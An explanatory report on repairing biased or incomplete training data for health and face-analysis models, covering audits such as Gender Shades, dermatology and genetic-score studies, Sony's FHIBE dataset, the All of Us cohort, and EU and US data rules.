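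Placing more emphasis on an undersampled group may work as well as generating synthetic data for it. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes an experiment in which a medical image model was 66.75% accurate at first, 74.75% accurate with more emphasis on the undersampled group, and 71.75% accurate with generated images. The difference between the two remedies is small enough to be due to chance. In tabular health data, synthetic records can make predictions worse. *SynthCraft* reports that adding synthetic people from particular ethnic groups to an American health survey lowered the AUC for predicting past heart attacks, both overall and within groups. The original model was already about equally accurate for every group, so there was little disparity to correct.

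### Which repair reaches which fault

| Fault | Repair that can reach it | What no repair can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people from a group | More weight for the group, worst-group training, synthetic examples | Patterns found only in people who are absent from the records |
| Blank entries | A marker, or imputation if the records show why entries are blank | The missing value for a particular person |
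| Blanks recorded as "no" | A separate adjustment for each group | Which of the people marked "no" should be "yes" |
| Mismeasured entries | Subtracting the average error, if some patients also had a better test | The random part of each person's error |
| Scattered label errors | Automatic detection followed by expert review | Outcomes for which no other evidence survives |
| Labels wrong in one direction | A better label from the same records, such as illness instead of spending | True outcomes that no part of the records captures |
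| Outcomes never observed | Upper and lower limits, or comparisons between decision-makers | What a test would have found in a particular person |
| Wrong group labels | Self-reports from linked records, or adjustment for known error rates | How people whom nobody asked describe themselves |

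## Collecting more representative and complete data

When existing records lack the information a model needs, someone has to collect it. Several models became more accurate for a minority group after developers added new data, but in most cases they made other changes at the same time.

### Face analysis software after *Gender Shades*

In August 2018, fifteen months after the first tests for *Gender Shades*, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the latest versions of the three programs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released updates within about six months of seeing the original results. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the four groups.

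| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in every program, but their rate had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The rate for lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, barely changed. The photographs were the same, so most of the original errors were avoidable, even if dark skin was poorly exposed.

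Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that publicity pushed the three named companies to act. However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved since then.

Microsoft and IBM stressed the importance of training data when they announced their updates. Neither disclosed enough for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from new images and how much from changes to the model. The companies may also have tuned their software to pictures like those in the audit. Buolamwini and Gebru had not shared the photographs, but their paper explained how to reassemble the set, and IBM tested its program on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the re-audit, because it counted only answers the program gave with at least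 99% confidence.

Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, changed only the images used to train a model. They merged several public collections into one with more equal numbers from each combination of age, race and sex. A model trained on it correctly classified 72% of Black women, compared with 65% and 55% for models trained on two older collections. Its accuracy was 79% for White women, compared with 79% and 83%, and 74% for Black men, compared with 76% and 93%. The gaps between groups therefore narrowed partly because results for other groups got worse. Each model also seems to have been tested on images from its own collection, so the differences may partly reflect how difficult the test images were.

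### Skin disease on darker skin

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. The collection includes 208 images of light skin and 207 of dark skin, matched as far as possible by diagnosis, age, sex and date. The researchers fine-tuned two existing cancer detection models by continuing their training on some of these images, then tested them on the rest. They repeated this with 20 random splits.

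| AUC | Light skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, before | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

On dark skin, DeepDerm's performance improved from chance level to moderately useful, and the performance gap between light and dark skin disappeared in both models. Each test split contained only about ten cancers on dark skin, so small differences between the final figures mean little.

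The new training images differed from the earlier ones in more than skin tone. They came from the same clinics as the test images, showed a similar mix of diseases and were labelled from biopsies, whereas many earlier skin datasets relied on dermatologists' opinions of a photograph. In a test on the common diseases in the Stanford images, the majority vote of three dermatologists identified 93% of the cancers on light skin and 62% of those on dark skin, though only 16 cancers were on dark skin.

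The diseases also differed between the two groups, despite the matching. Common types made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin, but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. A model trained without the rarer cancers would do worse on dark skin even if skin colour did not affect its predictions. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, the gap disappeared for a third model, ModelDerm, but remained for DeepDerm and HAM10000.

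The researchers also retrained DeepDerm on its original images with three methods meant to make models work equally well across groups, including Group DRO. None narrowed the gap between light and dark skin, which supports the case for new data. But the researchers had grouped the images by source and diagnosis instead of skin tone, so the methods did not directly optimise for equal results across skin tones.

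Later research suggests that gaps in the diseases covered by training data can cause more errors than gaps in the skin types covered. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model on cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. The correct diagnosis was among the model's top three for 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. Errors were associated with certain categories of disease but not with demographic factors. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of diseases in the model's original data, accuracy rose to 84% and 79% without any retraining. Retraining with extra examples of rarer conditions raised accuracy to 85% and 83% on the clinics' actual mix. Refitting only the last layer worked as well, so the new examples probably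 account for most of the gain. Google funded the study, and only 63 of the cases had either of the two darkest skin types, too few to rule out a gap in accuracy for those patients.

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) compared the two effects more directly. A model trained on images of skin cancer scored 0.62 for balanced accuracy on familiar diseases and 0.21 on a collection of mostly other conditions, where random guessing among the seven categories would score 0.14. On the Stanford images, the gap between skin tones ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and the lightest-skinned group sometimes had the lowest score. These gaps probably overstate the effect of skin tone, because each is the difference between the highest and lowest of three scores, and with only 55 to 77 test images per group, chance alone would produce a gap.

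*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pools results from many studies and finds that models are still less accurate on darker skin, with an AUC 0.07 lower. Training on equal numbers of images of lighter and darker skin may not be enough to close this gap. In a small experiment in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, a model trained to identify two cancers from images of lighter skin was more accurate than one trained on the same number of images of darker skin.

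A clinic in Nairobi or Lagos needs pictures of the conditions its own patients have, on their skin. *PASSION for Dermatology* (2024) describes such a collection from sub-Saharan Africa and a plan to extend it to more conditions.

### Genetic risk scores

A genetic risk score predicts disease from a person's DNA. For each of many DNA variants, it multiplies the number of copies a person carries by a weight estimated from a large study, then adds up the results. Many of these variants are markers, which have no effect themselves but which people often inherit together with a nearby harmful variant. How often this happens differs between populations.

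Suppose that in people of European ancestry, the harmful variant is found on 90% of chromosomes that carry the marker and 10% of those that don't. The marker's weight will be 80% (90% minus 10%) of the variant's effect. If the figures in another population are 40% and 30%, the correct weight there is 10% of the effect, so the European weight is eight times too large.

Martin, Kanai and colleagues reported in *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (2019) that about 79% of participants in genetic studies were of European descent. They tested polygenic scores based on European data on 17 traits, such as height and blood measurements. Compared with Europeans, accuracy, measured as the share of variation the scores explained, was 37% lower for people of South Asian ancestry, 50% lower for people of East Asian ancestry and 78% lower for people of African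 ancestry.

They also built scores from British and Japanese studies of equal size, and each set of scores predicted better for people of the same ancestry. This is closer to a controlled test than the face and skin examples, because the method and the number of participants were the same. But the Japanese study recruited hospital patients, while the British study recruited volunteers from the general population, so ancestry was not the only difference.

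### How Sony collected a set of test photographs

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is an example of careful data collection. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories. Developers may use the photographs to test software for tasks such as face detection, but may use them to train only tools that detect or reduce bias.

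Sony hired outside companies to recruit participants. Everyone had to be an adult, pass a short English test and sign a consent form that explained the risks, including deepfakes. Recruiters could not pay for referrals or help participants with the forms, because either might have put pressure on them. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. When someone withdraws, Sony asks everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version.

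The companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people who submitted photographs was 12 times that minimum. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from the photographs. Paid annotators marked features such as the outline of the body, and other workers checked the annotations.

Sony received 28,703 photographs. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the sender might not have been the person in the picture. Staff then checked 400 remaining participants, found pictures of 14 of them online, and removed those 14 too. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay contributed to the fraud. The recruiters offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older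 people, which made it more profitable to submit someone else's photographs.

Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000. The total was roughly $74 per published photograph, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. Even at the collection price of $10.75 per image, a training set of ten million photographs would cost more than $100 million.

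FHIBE still omits or underrepresents some groups. Africa supplied 45% of the photographs and Asia and Oceania 41%, but low-income countries supplied only 0.3%. According to Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, older people and people with lighter skin are underrepresented. The rules excluded residents of mainland China and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, probably because of privacy laws. The English test excluded others. When the researchers grouped people by the combination of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, the median group had nine photographs.

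### An American health cohort

A health cohort has to collect a lot of data about each person and stay in touch for years. The largest American attempt to include people whom earlier studies missed is All of Us, which the National Institutes of Health opened nationally in 2018 with a goal of one million participants. Volunteers consent, answer survey questions, including ones about their race and ethnicity, and can share their medical records. Those who also give samples and have measurements taken receive $25.

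The 2024 genetic data release from the US All of Us research programme covered 245,388 people. About 77% belonged to groups that medical research has historically underrepresented, including older, poorer and rural people, and 46% belonged to underrepresented racial and ethnic minorities. Collection on this scale depends on public money, and Congress cut the programme's budget from $541 million in 2023 to $357 million in 2024.

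The participants are volunteers, so they may be healthier or more trusting of doctors than others in their group. People in prison cannot enrol, and people who read neither English nor Spanish have difficulty taking part. The medical records that participants share come from ordinary clinics. If a doctor never tested someone for an infection or never asked about a family history, that information is still missing after the person joins the cohort.

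### Deciding what to collect next

A hospital that finds its model less accurate for one group could collect data from more people in that group, record more about each patient, check the labels, or follow up patients whom doctors did not test. Accuracy figures depend on the labels, so it makes sense to examine the labels before interpreting the figures.

1. Compare the training records with the patients who will use the service, by diagnosis and clinic as well as by group. If a kind of patient is almost absent, the hospital needs more people of that kind. In Rikhye and colleagues' study, this comparison would have pointed to rare skin conditions.
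2. Ask specialists to re-examine a sample of records from each group without seeing the original label. If they disagree with the records more often for one group, or mostly in one direction, the hospital needs better labels.
3. Count the patients in each group whose outcome nobody checked, and test a random sample of them. If the sample reveals many missed cases, the hospital needs to follow up more of the untested.
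4. Train the model on a quarter, half and all of the group's records. If its error on separate test records is still falling steeply, more records from the group should help.
5. If the error has levelled off and the labels are sound, look for the patients on whom the remaining errors are concentrated, and ask what a doctor would want to know about them. The hospital then needs new features, such as the fever medicine in the earlier example.

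A purely random sample of records can contain too few missed infections for specialists to study. If 50 of 1,000 patients have an infection and doctors miss ten of them, only about one in 96 of the patients recorded as uninfected is infected. Specialists who re-examined 200 of those patients' records would expect to find about two missed infections. The hospital should therefore include more records of high-risk patients, and allow for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

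For the fourth step, suppose the model's error for the group is 30% with 500 records, 26% with 1,000 and 24% with 2,000. The second doubling reduced the error by half as much as the first. If that pattern continues, 4,000 records will give an error of 23%, and adding more will never bring it below 22%. Recruiting 2,000 more people to gain one percentage point may be a poor use of money if a single new question on the admission form could do more. A hospital should test the question in a small trial before changing the form for everyone.

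Detailed records can help researchers find ways to improve accuracy without collecting data from more people. Xiang and colleagues found that three face verification models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and traced this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. They suggest making the models less sensitive to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more women's faces. In another test, a face detector performed worse on men partly because some of them were bald.

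### Objections to collecting more data

People missing from a dataset may have good reasons to stay out of it. Immigrants who avoid clinics because they fear the authorities could be put at greater risk if a researcher recorded their address. Efforts to make datasets more diverse have also led to abuses of privacy. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr under open licences. Those people had not agreed to let a company use their faces for face recognition research.

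Consent, withdrawal rights and limits on what researchers keep can reduce this risk. Sony, for example, painted over bystanders and number plates in its photographs, and published data on disability and pregnancy only as totals. But withdrawing a photograph cannot undo software or research that others have already based on it. Collecting no more data than necessary also helps. A dataset for measuring a model's errors can be much smaller than one for training it.

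Paid recruitment also raises a concern about who benefits. About 72% of FHIBE's photographs came from lower-middle-income countries, but much of the value of better software may go to companies and customers in richer ones. Generous pay partly addresses this concern, but it can also lead someone who badly needs money to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. A fairer arrangement would also give participants' communities a say in how the data are used and access to the results. For instance, a project that collects skin images in African clinics could commit to providing the finished tool there.

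Better data can also make a harmful system work better. Face recognition that identifies Black people more accurately should cause fewer wrongful arrests, but it also makes it easier for police to track Black protesters. FHIBE's terms forbid using it to evaluate software for law enforcement. However, Hutiri and Hoag say that Sony will not monitor how people use the dataset after downloading it, so the ban depends largely on users' honesty. Whether police should have such software at all should be decided before anyone recruits volunteers to improve it.

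Merging data from several sources is cheaper than recruiting, but it can introduce errors. Suppose a developer has 9,000 images of light skin from a cancer clinic, where 20% of lesions are malignant, and adds 1,000 images of dark skin from a general practice, where 2% are malignant. The merged set is more diverse, but a model trained on it can learn that lesions on dark skin are rarely cancer. It would then underestimate the risk of cancer in dark-skinned patients at the cancer clinic. To avoid this, the developer should look for images of both light and dark skin from each source and make sure the sources define their labels the same way. If that is impossible, the developer should at least test the model on dark-skinned patients from the clinic that will use it.

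### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data used to train and test "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that assess borrowers or job applicants and those in many medical devices. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the places and settings where it will operate.

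The wording allows some errors and gaps, and does not require equal numbers from every group. A hospital system for one city, for example, needs data that suit that city's patients. Developers must also examine their data for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. They must state what they assume the data measure, which should at least reveal when a label such as spending is being used as a proxy.

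European privacy law generally restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health. Article 10 makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems when using such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the developer applies strong security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
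- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other organisation receives the data or gains access to them.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why the sensitive data were necessary and why other data would not do.

The exception permits the use of sensitive data but does not require anyone to provide them. A bank that has never asked applicants about their ethnicity still has to ask them or estimate it using one of the error-prone methods described earlier.

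Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission also proposed extending the exception for sensitive data to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk.

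The law does not say how much checking is enough, and Ceccon and colleagues argue that this leaves developers unsure what counts as compliance. They propose that developers publish a "Data Bias Profile", which would measure underrepresentation, label bias and how well the features predict a person's group. The profile would make datasets easier to compare, but it relies only on the dataset, so it could not show that doctors had overlooked infections in one group.

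### The direction of American rules

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 10, and the federal government has been moving away from such requirements. A 2024 health department rule on discrimination in federally funded health programmes required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It did not require the training data to be representative. Another rule from the same period required makers of certified health record software to inform users about the predictive tools they supply, including how well the training data represented different groups. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping that requirement.

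An April 2025 executive order also directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", which is harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral. A model trained on incomplete records can cause such harm.

Hospitals can still set their own conditions when they buy software. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, says federal requirements are being narrowed and urges health system leaders to demand transparency from vendors. The article includes a checklist for auditing tools before purchase and sample contract clauses. It also suggests a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients, which may have few staff for such audits.
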